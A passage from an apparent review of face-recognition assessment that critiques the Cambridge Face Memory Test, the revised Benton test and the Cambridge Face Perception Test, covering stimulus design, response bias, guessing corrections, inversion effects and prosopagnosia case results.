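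The CFMT varies pose and lighting, which affect every face in similar ways, but removes much of the individual variation by using neutral expressions and retouched skin. The photograph-sorting task suggests that removing this variation matters. People who did not know the two faces made far too many piles, but they put photographs of both people in the same pile less than 1 per cent of the time. They had trouble seeing that two unlike pictures showed the same person, and controlled photographs make this easier.

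Jenkins (2011) suggests that researchers ignored this variability for so long because people recognise familiar faces so easily that they don't notice how much the pictures differ. As an example of the trouble this caused, Young and Burton note that people in the 1970s were scoring very well on laboratory tests of face memory while courts were convicting innocent people on the word of confident eyewitnesses. Bruce pointed out in 1982 that the laboratory tests used the same photographs at study and at test. The CFMT avoids this in 54 of its 72 items, but very similar pictures raise a milder form of the same worry.

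*Predicting Performances on Processing and Memorizing East Asian Faces from Brain Activities* defends the CFMT by arguing that its changes of view and lighting resemble those people encounter in everyday life. That is true, but it does not address individual variation. Better evidence comes from *Normative data for two challenging tests of face matching under ecological conditions* (Stacchi, Huguenin-Elie and colleagues, 2020), in which 181 people took several face tests. In one, they matched photographs taken 25 years apart, and in another they sorted 40 varied photographs by identity. Among the top performers, results on these two tests predicted scores on a longer version of the CFMT, and vice versa. Two other tests, which used clear frontal photographs, did not reliably predict performance on any of these three.

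So the CFMT's controlled pictures seem to test an ability that people also use with messy ones. But this analysis concerned people who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces, and it may not hold for people who are face-blind.

### The revised Benton test

Murray and colleagues kept the Benton test's original format but replaced all the photographs in their revision, the BFRT-r. This was the opposite of the approach used for the CFMT.

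| | CFMT | BFRT-r |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pictures | Controlled photographs with the same range of poses and lighting for every man | Laboratory photographs and the men's own pictures, from different days within a year and often from different cameras |
| Skin | Blemishes removed | No retouching, so blemishes and skin tone vary |
| Hair | Cropped from every picture | Visible on the target, with the options cropped around the hairline |
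| Pose and lighting | The same for all options in an item | Different from picture to picture |
| Target during the choice | Out of sight | In view |

Cropping the target and the options differently makes it harder to match hair outlines, and making the target larger makes it harder to compare the images directly. Murray and colleagues collected pictures of 130 men and used 76 of them. A member of the team chose distractors who looked like the target, and pilot results supported those choices. The instructions include a warning that a man's hairstyle may have changed between pictures, so that nobody loses points by assuming it must be the same.

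A sample of 100 young adults averaged 78.2 per cent on the BFRT-r and 80.4 per cent on the computerised test with the original pictures. Guessing gives 46.3 per cent on either test, and the lowest score on the BFRT-r was 55.6 per cent. The average was only about one point out of 54 lower with the varied photographs, which is surprising if variability is what makes strangers' faces hard to recognise. However, the distractors and the cropping changed too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variability. Everyone also took the BFRT-r first, and practice could have raised their scores on the original pictures. Murray and colleagues doubt that it did, because those scores were close to the ones Rossion and Michel had published.

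They then tested 31 people with developmental prosopagnosia, who averaged 67.7 per cent on the BFRT-r against 77.6 per cent for 129 unimpaired people of similar age. With the original pictures, the averages were 74.9 and 82.2 per cent. The gap between the groups was about ten points with the new photographs and seven with the originals, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

The individual results are less encouraging. Murray and colleagues counted a score as impaired if it was at least 1.7 standard deviations worse than the average for unimpaired people. On accuracy alone, four of the 31 people were impaired on the BFRT-r and two on the test with the original pictures. Of the 16 people who showed some sign of a perceptual problem, 12 did so only in their slow times. The other 15 were in the normal range for both accuracy and time on both tests.

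These normal scores may be genuine, since the test measures perception and not memory. The cutoff is also rather lenient. Scores among the unimpaired older adults varied so much that the cutoff is about 59 per cent, only 12 points above guessing. Murray and colleagues say more research is needed on whether people still use the eyebrows and the remaining traces of hair. Repeating Duchaine and Weidenfeld's experiment with the new photographs would test this directly.

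Even when a test uses varied photographs, people may not respond to the face as a whole. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* (Tree, Jones and Kramer, 2025) discusses five tests of matching strangers' faces that had nearly identical procedures but different photographs, some taken months apart with different devices. Scores on the tests correlated at only 0.18 to 0.44. Tree and colleagues think that people rely on tricks that suit particular pictures, such as comparing facial hair, and that tests of this kind therefore give little information about everyday face recognition. Their criticism also applies to the BFRT-r, which Tree helped to create.

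The CFMT better controls how the options differ. Its three faces share the same pose, lighting and level of noise, so little except the face can reveal the right answer. In the BFRT-r, an option may happen to share its lighting or picture quality with the target, which can cause a false pass if the option shows the right man and a false fail if it shows someone else. However, the BFRT-r better controls cues that last through a single photographic session, and it requires people to recognise a man despite ordinary changes in his appearance. The tests also differ in whether people have to remember the target, so comparing their results cannot establish which kind of photograph works better.

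A designer could combine the advantages of controlled and natural photographs by photographing every target and distractor on several days with several cameras. The study pictures would come from some days and the test pictures from others, while the three options in each item would share a camera, a pose and a lighting setup. This would take many more sessions than the CFMT's approach. Where that is too expensive, Stacchi and colleagues advise giving the same people both a controlled test and a test with natural photographs.

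## Controlling timing, trials, instructions and responses

Even with well-chosen photographs, people can fail a face test because they misunderstood the task, ran out of time or pressed the wrong key. The procedure has to prevent these false fails without giving face-blind people a new way to pass. A CFMT session lasts 10 to 15 minutes and runs in this order:

| Stage | What the test-taker does | Scored items | Times each target appears |
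|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Learns Bart Simpson's face and picks it out three times | 0 | 0 |
| Learning | Sees three views of one man, picks him out three times, then does the same for the next man | 18 | 6 |
| First review | Looks at front views of all six men for 20 seconds | 0 | 1 |
| New views | Picks out whichever of the six men is present | 30 | 5 |
| Second review | Looks at the same six front views for 20 seconds | 0 | 1 |
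| Noise | Picks out whichever of the six men is present, in grainy pictures | 24 | 4 |
| Total | | 72 | 17 |

### From Bart Simpson to the noisy faces

Duchaine and Nakayama included the practice stage to make people familiar with the procedure. The test-taker is told to memorise the faces that follow, then sees Bart Simpson turned partly to the left, from the front, and turned partly to the right, for three seconds each. Each of the next three items shows one of those views beside two other cartoon faces, and the test-taker presses 1, 2 or 3 to choose Bart. None of the faces from the scored test appears, so nobody gets extra practice at recognising them. Bart is very easy to recognise, so anyone who gets these items wrong has probably misunderstood the task or the keys, and the tester can explain again before any answers count.

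The first of the six men then appears in the same three views, again for three seconds each, followed by three items that reuse those pictures. This repeats for the other five men. Duchaine and Nakayama chose six targets because they judged that number difficult but manageable after such brief exposures.

The test is too hard for some children. Dalrymple and colleagues used a children's version with only four targets for those aged nine and under. Even so, ordinary seven-year-olds scored so close to guessing that the test could not identify the youngest face-blind children, who had little room to score lower. Three children aged five and six got between 38 and 44 per cent right, when guessing gives 33, but their scores were not reliably below those of the seven-year-olds.

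The 20-second review gives people a little over three seconds per face. Before the next 30 items, test-takers learn that each one will contain one of the six men. Until then, only one man at a time could be the right answer, so without this instruction someone might keep looking for the last man they studied and fail most of the section. The 24 noisy items follow the second review and use the same question and keys.

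Everyone taking the CFMT gets the same 94 seconds of study time, including reviews. *Object recognition ability predicts category learning with medical images* describes a similar test with unfamiliar objects, which fixed study time at 20 seconds so that differences in study time would not affect scores. The CFMT has no time limit for responses, however, as *Individual differences in face identity processing* notes, so slow or cautious people are not penalized and everyone can answer all 72 items.

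Anyone rebuilding the test should work from the 2006 paper, because some later descriptions are wrong. *Orientation-invariance of individual differences in three face processing tasks* describes each item as having six faces instead of three, which would halve the score expected from guessing. *Differences between and within individuals, and subprocesses of face cognition* describes the three study views as appearing together for three seconds, which would cut the study time for each man from nine seconds to three.

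### One order for everyone, and no feedback

Duchaine and Nakayama randomized the order of the 30 new views once and used that order for every test-taker. They did the same with the 24 noisy items. This is common in research on differences between people, according to *Using scene proximity judgments to study food-specific recognition ability*. If the computer reshuffled the items for each person, one person might see the hardest lighting straight after the review and another at the end of the section, and their scores could differ because of the order.

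*Mindreading quality versus quantity* points out that tiredness and practice can make scores unreliable even when everyone does the tasks in the same order. In the CFMT, the noisy items always come last, so the scores alone can't show how much of those items' difficulty comes from the noise and how much from having spent ten minutes looking at similar young men's faces. A fixed order is still reasonable for comparing people, but a researcher who wanted to compare items would have to vary it.

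Test-takers never find out whether an answer was right. Duchaine and Nakayama do not explain this choice, but with feedback, scores would depend partly on how well people learn from being corrected. People probably learn during the test anyway. Duchaine and Nakayama expected repeated viewing to improve memory for the targets. Someone who recognises a target under new lighting has gained another view of him, whereas someone who chooses a stranger may start to remember the stranger. Small differences in ability could therefore grow during the session.

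### How often the faces come up

People taking the CFMT can answer by choosing the face that feels more familiar than the other two, without saying which of the six men it is. If every distractor were a new face, this feeling would be very reliable, because the target would be the only face in the item that the test-taker had seen before.

Duchaine and Nakayama made familiarity less useful by repeating many of the distractors. The 72 items use 46 men to fill 144 distractor places, so each man appears about three times on average. But no target is ever a distractor, and by the last item the test-taker has seen the target 16 times and a typical distractor only two or three times. A vague sense of how often a face has come up would therefore still favour the right answer. This probably causes few false passes, since people need some memory for faces to have that sense at all. Still, a good score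 is better evidence that someone finds the right faces familiar than that they know who each one is.

A designer could remove the difference in test appearances by using only 12 distractors and showing each of them 12 times, as often as each target appears among the options. But people would then have to remember which faces they had been told to learn, and someone who remembered every face perfectly could fail by forgetting where they had first seen it. *The role of expansion and adaptability of face-space for individual differences* lists repeated distractors among the reasons a longer version of the CFMT gets harder as it goes on, because these faces become familiar too. The original compromise seems sensible for a test that has to be usable with patients.

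### Checking that people understood and tried

Practice items reveal gross misunderstandings, but not later lapses in concentration. Mixing in items that anyone who is trying will get right can detect these lapses. Berger, Fry and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct abilities associated with matching same identity faces vs. discriminating different faces*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, and 30 of the 210 pairs were the same photograph cropped differently. Participants got about 99 per cent of these right, so carelessness cannot explain many of their errors on the other pairs. The first 18 items of the CFMT can serve a similar purpose, although some face-blind people make mistakes on them.

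Another remedy is to give people the same test with something other than faces. Dalrymple and colleagues gave face-blind children a bicycle memory test in the same format as the face test, and all the children who took it scored normally. Trouble understanding the instructions, using the keys or remembering pictures in general is therefore much less likely to explain their poor scores with faces.

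Such checks matter more in online testing, because nobody is in the room to notice a confused test-taker. Murray and colleagues discarded unusually slow answers and those given in under 150 milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone to have looked at the faces. They also found that in their two Benton tests, some participants clicked the same face more than once on trials with three right answers, and the repeated click earned no credit. The CFMT avoids this problem because each item takes a single key press.

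A brief instruction about speed may change what a test measures. Mishra, Fry and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivity of face matching assessments to detect face perception impairments*, report that average accuracy on the Benton test is about three quarters of a standard deviation lower when people are told to be quick as well as accurate. The comparison is across studies, so other differences may have contributed. Still, a tester who adds or drops such an instruction should not use norms collected under the old instructions.

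### Taking the target off the screen

The most important timing decision in the CFMT is to remove the study pictures before the test-taker chooses a face. Someone who compares faces feature by feature, as people can on the Benton test, therefore has to decide in advance which features to remember for six men at once, then find those features from a different angle.

The drawback is that the test now mixes memory with perception. Mishra and colleagues note that changing the pictures does little to separate the two, because new lighting and viewpoints make faces harder both to match and to remember. *Independent measurement of face perception, face matching, and face memory* gives some idea of how much the CFMT depends on abilities that people can use while the faces are in view. In a sample of more than 1,100 people, two other measures together explained 27.3 per cent of the variance in CFMT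 scores: how accurately people matched faces, and how closely their judgements of resemblance agreed with those of face recognition software. The remaining 73 per cent includes memory, but also luck and whatever the two measures missed.

The delay between study and test is also short, a few seconds in the learning stage and a few minutes at most after a review. People who remember faces for five minutes but forget them by the following week could pass. *EGEFACE* describes a study by Davis and colleagues in which a significant share of people with exceptional scores on the longer CFMT did no better than a control group when the test phase was delayed. This suggests the concern is real, at least among top scorers. A longer delay would be closer to everyday life, but it costs more, and some participants don't return.

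### The Cambridge Face Perception Test

To find out whether a low CFMT score comes from poor perception, a researcher needs a second test that makes little demand on memory. Duchaine, Germine and Nakayama introduced such a test, the Cambridge Face Perception Test (CFPT), in 2007. They took the idea from a colour-sorting test, according to *Face Perception Tests*, a page from Duchaine's laboratory.

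The test-taker sees a target face turned partly to one side above six faces seen from the front, and has one minute to arrange the six from most to least like the target. Each of the six blends the target with a different man, and the target's share falls from 88 per cent to 28 per cent in equal steps. The target stays on screen, so the task requires almost no memory. The difference in viewpoint makes it harder to compare single features. The test-taker sorts eight sets of upright faces and the same eight sets upside down.

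The score counts how many places each face is from its correct position. Swapping two neighbours costs two errors, and reversing the whole row costs 5 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 18, so the maximum over eight upright sorts is 144. In a random arrangement of six faces, the errors average

(6² − 1)/3 ≈ 11.7 per sort,

or 93.3 over the eight, which is the chance level that *Face individual identity recognition* gives. Some researchers convert errors into a percentage of the maximum avoided. On that scale, random sorting scores about 35 per cent, and 50 per cent is a poor result.

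Together, the two tests can separate trouble remembering faces from trouble seeing them, which neither test can do alone. One 20-year-old woman in the study by Dalrymple and colleagues scored 44 per cent on the CFMT, where the control group averaged 89, but 76 per cent on the CFPT, close to the control average of 79. She seems to see faces well enough but have trouble remembering them. In all ten face-blind adults with normal CFPT scores, the gap between the two tests was reliably larger than the usual gap among controls. *A new approach to diagnosing and researching developmental prosopagnosia* reports that researchers rarely diagnose prosopagnosia with the CFPT but commonly use it to divide cases in this way.

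Lowering the demand on memory introduced new confounds, however. Murray and colleagues list three: the test-taker has to be good with a mouse, work within a strict time limit, and follow instructions that are complicated for older people and patients, especially online. *Prosopagnosia is highly comorbid in individuals with probable developmental coordination disorder* used the CFPT with people who probably have a movement disorder, and they had to drag the faces into order within 60 seconds. Some of them may have lost points because they dragged slowly or clumsily, rather than because they had trouble perceiving faces. Researchers could easily check this by letting people pick the faces in order with key presses and no time limit.

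The time limit varies between versions of the test. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* used a version that allows only 40 seconds per sort. Dalrymple and colleagues allowed a minute. Their controls took 32 seconds on average, but eight of the 16 face-blind adults averaged more than 40. With the shorter limit, those eight would have had to hurry or leave sorts unfinished, so scores from the two versions may not be comparable.

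In pilot work, Dalrymple and colleagues found that children struggled with the idea of sorting faces along a scale, so the team wrote a new test. The child presses a key to choose which of three blended faces looks most like the target, with no time limit. This removed all three confounds that Murray and colleagues list. The children and adults therefore took different perception tests, but Dalrymple and colleagues think the tests are similar enough that this is unlikely to explain why impaired perception was more common among the children.

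White, Rivolta and colleagues (2017), in *Face matching impairment in developmental prosopagnosia*, make the more basic objection that people taking the CFPT judge how much different men resemble one another, and never have to decide whether two pictures show the same man. Judging resemblance may be necessary for recognising someone, but it isn't the same task.

### Answering "different" when unsure

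Researchers can test whether people can identify a face without remembering it by showing them two photographs and asking whether they are of the same person. White and colleagues did this with 160 pairs of internet photographs of minor celebrities, half of them showing one person and half showing two. Six people with developmental prosopagnosia got 79.7 per cent right, against 87.8 per cent for the controls. They did worse than controls from their own country on pairs showing the same person, but about as well on pairs showing different people.

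This could mean that face-blind people have particular trouble seeing that two unlike pictures show the same person. It could also reflect a *response bias*, a tendency to favour one answer regardless of the evidence. Suppose Anna and Ben each know the answers to half of the 80 "same" pairs and half of the 80 "different" pairs. When Anna is unsure, she tosses a coin, so she gets about 60 of each kind right. When Ben is unsure, he answers "different", so he gets 40 "same" pairs and all 80 "different" pairs right. They know equally much and both score about 120 out of 160, but Ben looks far worse if only the "same" pairs are counted.

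Researchers separate ability from bias with two formulas. If H is the proportion of "same" pairs that a person calls "same", and F is the proportion of "different" pairs that they wrongly call "same", then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A positive bias is a lean towards "different" and a negative one a lean towards "same". White and colleagues found that their face-blind group had both lower sensitivity and more of a lean towards "different". Their group averages on an easier set of pairs, the Glasgow Face Matching Test, allow a rough illustration. The controls called 90.7 per cent of "same" pairs and 18.3 per cent of "different" pairs "same", which gives a sensitivity of 2.2 and a bias of −0.21. The figures for the face-blind group are 1.5 and −0.04. On these numbers, it was the controls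 who leaned, towards "same".

Six people are too few to settle whether "same" pairs are especially difficult. Berger and colleagues tested 43 people with developmental prosopagnosia and found no consistent pattern. Which kind of pair was harder depended on how the pictures differed. The researchers suggest that a bias in a few participants could have produced the earlier result, which seems quite possible in a group of six.

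Other people are often biased too, though not always in the same direction. In *Contributions of face processing, social anhedonia and mentalizing*, participants got 64.8 per cent of "same" pairs right and 82.9 per cent of "different" pairs. Those who did better on one kind tended to do worse on the other (a correlation of −0.53), as one would expect if people differ in how readily they say "same". By contrast, participants in *Matching Faces Against the Clock* were biased towards "same", and the bias grew during a test with time limits. White and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became more reluctant to say "same" after inhaling carbon dioxide, which makes them briefly anxious. A nervous patient and a relaxed one with the same ability may therefore score differently on each kind of pair.

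The bias can also change the total when one answer is correct more often than the other. Dalrymple and colleagues gave their adults a memory test in which 50 faces appeared one at a time, and people said whether each was old or new. Only 20 of the 50 were from the study list. Someone who answered "new" every time would score 60 per cent, and two of the face-blind adults scored lower than that. The children instead saw an old face and a new one together and had to pick the old one.

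In a *forced-choice* test, the test-taker must pick one of a fixed set of options, exactly one of which is right. The CFMT uses three faces. A person who is reluctant to say they recognise anyone is equally reluctant about all three, so the reluctance cannot affect which one they choose. They can still favour a position, such as the middle face or whichever key is under the index finger. A designer can keep this preference from biasing scores by putting the right answer in each position equally often.

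Forced choice also cannot measure how often people mistake a stranger for someone they know when no familiar face is present, because every CFMT item includes a target. Berger and colleagues mention that people with prosopagnosia often report taking two different people for the same person. A researcher who wants to measure that mistake when no target is present needs some items without a target and a "none of these" option, and has to deal with bias again.

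### What guessing earns

A person who guesses at all 72 three-option items gets 24 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(72 × 1/3 × 2/3) = 4. About 5 per cent of guessers would score 31 or more, and about 3 per cent would score 32 or more. Only about 3 per cent would score 16 or less, so a score that low suggests that the test-taker misread the instructions and perhaps chose faces they had not seen.

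Guessing on the 54 items with new pictures gives 18 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. About 3 per cent of guessers would get 25 or more.

The same reasoning gives a correction for guessing. Suppose a person knows the answer to some proportion k of the items and guesses at the rest. They will get k right from knowledge and a third of the remainder by luck, so the proportion correct is p = k + (1 − k)/3. Solving for k gives

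k = (p − 1/3) / (2/3).

Correcting for guessing lowers the students' average from 80 to 71 per cent, and that of the eight face-blind participants from 51 to 26 per cent. The correction doesn't change how people rank on a single test, but it helps in comparing tests with different numbers of options. A raw score of 70 per cent becomes 55 per cent on the CFMT but only 40 per cent on the Warrington test, where guessing gives half marks.

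The formula assumes that people either know an answer or have no idea, which is rarely true of faces. Someone who can always rule out one of the three men, but cannot choose between the other two, will get half the items right. The correction gives 25 per cent as the share of answers they knew, even though they never recognised a target.

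## Checking the test with upside-down faces and face-blind people

The 50 students who took the CFMT scored far above chance, and nearly all the items helped to separate good performers from poor ones. Duchaine and Nakayama checked the items by correlating students' results on each of the 54 harder ones with their total scores. Every student got the same result on one item, which left 53 correlations. These averaged 0.35, and only one was negative, at −0.004. They are inflated by about 0.05 because each item counts towards the total.

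Agreement among the items does not show that they measure face recognition, because the items would have agreed just as well if the students had relied on a general skill at remembering pictures. To check for this, Duchaine and Nakayama gave ordinary people a version of the test with all the faces upside down, and gave people with prosopagnosia the normal version.

### Why upside-down faces make a good comparison

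Turning a photograph upside down keeps every feature, shadow and speck of noise. Ewing, Mares and colleagues (2022), in *Orientation effects support specialist processing of upright unfamiliar faces*, call inverted faces an ideal match for upright ones in low-level visual features. But people have little experience with upside-down faces and recognise them badly. Inversion typically lowers accuracy by 15 to 25 percentage points for faces and by much less for many other kinds of object.

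The usual explanation is that people process an upright face as a whole but an upside-down face more like a collection of parts. Recordings of brain activity support this. Towler and Eimer (2016) measured the brain's electrical response when a face matched one seen just before. With upside-down faces, the response to a full match equaled the sum of the responses to matching inner features and matching outer ones. With upright faces, they found signs that the brain was matching the face as a whole.

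Duchaine and Weidenfeld had covered the faces and left the other cues visible. Turning the images upside down leaves everything visible but interferes with the way people normally recognise a face. Someone who relies on a mole or a leftover bit of hair can still find it upside down, so their score should be only a little lower than on the upright test. A drop as large as those in earlier face experiments would suggest that upright scores depend heavily on processes that work best for upright faces.

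### What happened when students took the test upside down

Duchaine and Nakayama tested 20 new people from the same student population, with every face upside down.

| Section | Items | Expected from guessing | Upright (50 people) | Upside down (20 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 18 | 6 | 17.8 | 16.2 |
| New views | 30 | 10 | 23.7 | 15.5 |
| Noise | 24 | 8 | 16.4 | 10.4 |
| Total | 72 | 24 | 57.9 | 42.1 |

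Average accuracy was 80.4 per cent with upright faces and 58.4 per cent with inverted ones, a drop of 22 points, which is about as large as in earlier experiments. The two groups' scores barely overlapped, since the highest score with inverted faces was 50 and the lowest with upright faces was 43.

The totals understate the effect because the learning items repeat the study photographs. People got 90 per cent of these right even upside down, probably because they remembered the pictures. On the other 54 items, the averages were 40.1 upright and 25.9 upside down. Correcting for guessing gives

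upright: (40.1/54 − 1/3) / (2/3) ≈ 0.61

upside down: (25.9/54 − 1/3) / (2/3) ≈ 0.22.

By this rough measure, people knew the answer to 61 per cent of the harder items when the faces were upright and 22 per cent when they were upside down, a drop of almost two thirds.

The source of the remaining 22 per cent is less clear. It could be a general skill at remembering pictures, which would be an alternative route, or face recognition working less well than usual. Leong, Ismail and Estudillo (2026), in *Task-specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences in face memory*, describe an unresolved dispute about whether inversion stops holistic processing or only weakens it. If inversion only weakens it, some of the 22 per cent still comes from the target ability.

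This remaining knowledge, whatever its source, is enough to affect diagnosis. On the students' norms, the usual cutoff for impairment is a score of 42 or less, and the average with upside-down faces was also 42. Roughly half of the 20 students scored high enough with upside-down faces to pass the upright test, and the one who scored 50 would have passed comfortably. A person with no specialised face processing but good general vision might therefore still pass the CFMT.

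Duchaine and Nakayama also did not test another kind of object upside down in the same format, so they could not tell how much of the 22-point drop came from the general difficulty of recognizing inverted pictures. Instead, they compared the drop with those in earlier studies that had used different tasks.

Inversion seems to make even simple picture matching slightly harder, which might explain some of the drop in CFMT scores. Ewing and colleagues asked 132 children and 37 adults to pick out photographs of one woman from photographs of a similar-looking woman. They also included very easy pictures, which were either copies of the target photograph or showed someone obviously different. Everyone in the final sample sorted the easy pictures correctly when upright, but 13 per cent of the six- and seven-year-olds and 2 per cent of the adults made mistakes on the upside-down ones. For adults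 the extra difficulty is probably small and unlikely to account for most of the drop on the CFMT. An inverted version of the Cambridge Car Memory Test, which has the same format, would give a better estimate of this difficulty.

### Eight people with prosopagnosia

Eight people who had contacted the laboratory about serious problems recognising others took the upright CFMT. Duchaine and Nakayama had already used a famous faces test and two memory tests with unfamiliar faces to confirm these problems. Two of the eight, M26 and M41, had suffered brain damage as young children, and the other six reported no head injury. Each label in the table gives the person's sex and age, and the CFMT scores are calculated from the published distances below the students' average.

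| Participant | CFMT score out of 72 | Standard deviations below average, CFMT | Standard deviations below average, famous faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| M26 | 25 | 4.2 | 11.6 |
| M41 | 27 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| F20 | 28 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| F46 | 35 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| M53 | 39 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| F29 | 40 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| F41 | 45 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| M57 | 53 | 0.6 | 8.5 |

The eight face-blind people averaged 36.5, which is 2.7 standard deviations below the students. Six of them scored below the cutoff and below all 50 students. Age probably doesn't explain the gap, because nine unimpaired people with an average age of 47 averaged 61.8, slightly better than the students.

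The paper's appendix gives a different average for the prosopagnosic group, 38.2. The main text's 36.5 is the right figure for these eight people, because it matches their individual scores. The appendix probably describes a larger group. Eight whole-number scores always average to a multiple of 0.125, so the appendix's section averages, which aren't multiples of 0.125, can't come from eight people. They fit a group of 13 exactly.

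The most informative results come from F46 and M53, who scored 35 and 39 on the CFMT. F46 had done well on several tests of telling objects apart, and M53 had scored normally on every test without faces that the researchers had given him. Both could have used general object recognition on the CFMT, so their poor scores suggest that it isn't enough to pass. A poor score from someone who also has trouble with objects wouldn't show this, because that person couldn't have relied on object recognition anyway. Duchaine and Nakayama conclude that the test forced F46 and M53 to rely on the specialised processes they lack.

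That conclusion is a little too strong if it means that general object recognition does not help at all. Both scores are well above guessing and within the range of the students who saw the faces upside down. The six people without known brain damage averaged 40, close to the students' average of 42 for upside-down faces. This would fit with prosopagnosic people and those students relying on similar general skills, though six people are too few to establish it. These skills seem to be enough to get some points but usually not enough to pass.

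### How the three tests compare

The same eight people also had scores on the two older tests. Duchaine and Nakayama used two standard deviations below the average as the cutoff for the CFMT and the Warrington test, and the official cutoff of 40 for the Benton test.

| Test | Classed as impaired | Percentage | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFMT | 6 of 8 | 75 | 2.7 |
| Warrington | 3 of 8 | 38 | 1.7 |
| Benton | 2 of 8 | 25 | 1.4 |

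The last column, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well each test separates impaired people from unimpaired ones. It is the same formula that gave sensitivity for the "same or different" tests. If H is the proportion of prosopagnosic people classed as impaired, and F is the proportion of unimpaired people wrongly classed as impaired, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

None of the 50 students fell below the CFMT cutoff, so F was zero. The formula has no finite answer in that case, and Duchaine and Nakayama used one in 50 instead. For the CFMT this gives

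d′ = z(0.75) − z(0.02) ≈ 0.67 + 2.05 ≈ 2.7.

They had not given the Warrington or Benton tests to any unimpaired people, so they assumed that nobody would have failed those tests either and used the same one in 50. This gives

Warrington: z(0.375) − z(0.02) ≈ −0.32 + 2.05 ≈ 1.7

Benton: z(0.25) − z(0.02) ≈ −0.67 + 2.05 ≈ 1.4.

All three calculations use the same F, so the d′ values add no information about how the tests differ beyond what the percentages show. Duchaine and Nakayama call their assumption charitable to the older tests, and it may be. If 5 per cent of unimpaired people failed the Benton test, its d′ would be only about 1.0. The CFMT's d′ is also inflated, because Duchaine and Nakayama set the cutoff using the same 50 students they then used to count false alarms.

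The percentages are very uncertain because only eight people were tested. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 97 per cent for the CFMT and from 3 to 65 per cent for the Benton test. Earlier studies with covered faces and with other prosopagnosic people also provide evidence against the older tests. However, some of the eight may perceive faces normally, in which case their Benton scores would be accurate.

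The number of people counted as impaired also depends on the norms. Duchaine and Nakayama judged the CFMT scores against their own students but took the averages for the older tests from the manuals. In *Face recognition impairments despite normal holistic processing and face space coding*, Susilo, McKone and colleagues (2010) used CFMT norms from 118 young Australians and New Zealanders, who averaged 55.0 with a standard deviation of 8.7. On those norms the cutoff would be about 37.5, and only four of the eight would count as impaired. That is still more than either older test detected, but only one more than the Warrington test.

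### The man who scored 53

M57 scored only slightly below the students' average, although he was one of the worst of the eight at recognising famous faces. He is B.C., the man who had identified his schoolmates by their jeans. In *Developmental prosopagnosia with normal configural processing*, Duchaine (2000) found that he could name only six of 25 famous people from their photographs, while unimpaired people averaged 23.6. He matched every name to the person's profession or another fact about them, so he knew who they all were.

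He had also found ways to pass both older tests. He scored 46 of 50 on the Warrington test. He scored 43 on the Benton test by comparing features, particularly eyebrows, and usually took more than a minute per item.

After seeing M57's CFMT score, the experimenter asked him how he had done so well. M57 said he had tried to "lust" after the faces instead of just memorising them. He had taken part in many face experiments, believed he processed faces differently when he was attracted to them, and wanted to see whether this would help. Duchaine and Nakayama think it may have worked, and cite experiments in which people remembered attractive faces better than unattractive ones.

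The evidence for this explanation is weak, since it rests on one session and M57's own account. Luck seems unlikely to be the whole reason, because it typically moves a score at this level by about four items and M57 was 11 points above the cutoff. But he may not have needed the strategy. The best student tested with upside-down faces scored 50, only three points less, and M57 had excellent general vision. In Duchaine's earlier tests, he had named 256 of 259 line drawings. He was also almost two and a half standard deviations above average at identifying objects in drawings partly hidden by snow-like splatters, a skill that might help with the noisy photographs. Testing him again on a version with different faces, once with the strategy and once without, would have shown whether it made a difference.

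For someone interpreting scores, exactly how he passed matters less than that he passed. If the CFMT had been his only test, a clinician would have found no sign of a problem that had affected his whole life. His case is why Duchaine and Nakayama advise using several tests. The famous faces test alone would have revealed his difficulty.

### How much the selection of participants matters

All eight people had already done badly on other tests of face memory. Most of them were therefore likely to do badly on the CFMT too. The group excluded anyone whose everyday difficulties did not show up on the earlier tests, so 75 per cent probably overestimates the share of people with prosopagnosia whom the CFMT detects.

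Later results with broader groups look much worse. *A new approach to diagnosing and researching developmental prosopagnosia* reports that the CFMT misses 50 to 65 per cent of people who believe they have the condition. Some of them may be wrong about their abilities, but the same study has evidence that many are not. The researchers used the CFPT to measure how much better people did with upright faces than with inverted ones. On their scale, the average advantage was 1.16 for unimpaired people, 0.35 for people who met the usual criteria for prosopagnosia, and 0.58 for people who believed they were face-blind but didn't meet the criteria. Both of the lower averages differed reliably from the unimpaired group's.

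So people whom researchers exclude for scoring too well do seem, as a group, to process upright faces unusually. Some of them probably have an impairment that the CFMT missed, but group averages cannot show which ones, and others may have no impairment.

### Whether the two checks concern the same mechanism

The two checks could both be evidence about one mechanism, holistic processing. On this view, inversion disrupts holistic processing, prosopagnosia is a failure of it, and the CFMT measures how well it works. M53 fits this view because he did badly on the CFMT and, in other tests, turning faces upside down made no difference to him. *Binocular rivalry reveals differential face processing in congenital prosopagnosia* mentions several studies in which inversion affected people with lifelong prosopagnosia less than it affected others.

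Face-blind people vary in how much inversion affects them. Leong, Ismail and colleagues (2024), in *The heterogeneity of holistic processing profiles in developmental prosopagnosia*, tested 17 people who reported severe trouble with faces and scored below 42 on the CFMT. In one task, participants saw a face for less than half a second, then picked out the same person from three faces seen from another angle. The faces were upside down in half the trials. As a group, the 17 showed a smaller drop in performance from inversion than 45 unimpaired people did, but only nine of them had an inversion effect reliably smaller than that of unimpaired people of similar age. Seven showed no deficit on this or any other measure of holistic processing in the study.

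The count of nine is uncertain. The inversion scores in the prosopagnosic group had a reliability of only 0.19, so many individual results could have come out differently on another day. The study is therefore also weak evidence that any particular person's holistic processing was normal.

Susilo and colleagues dealt with this problem by testing one woman, S.P., many times. She hadn't known she had trouble recognising faces until she took part in an experiment at 21. She scored 36 on the CFMT, below the second percentile of the Australian and New Zealand sample. On the famous faces test she identified 44 per cent of the people she knew, compared with an average of 85 per cent. On the CFPT she made 94 errors with upright faces, about as many as random sorting would produce.

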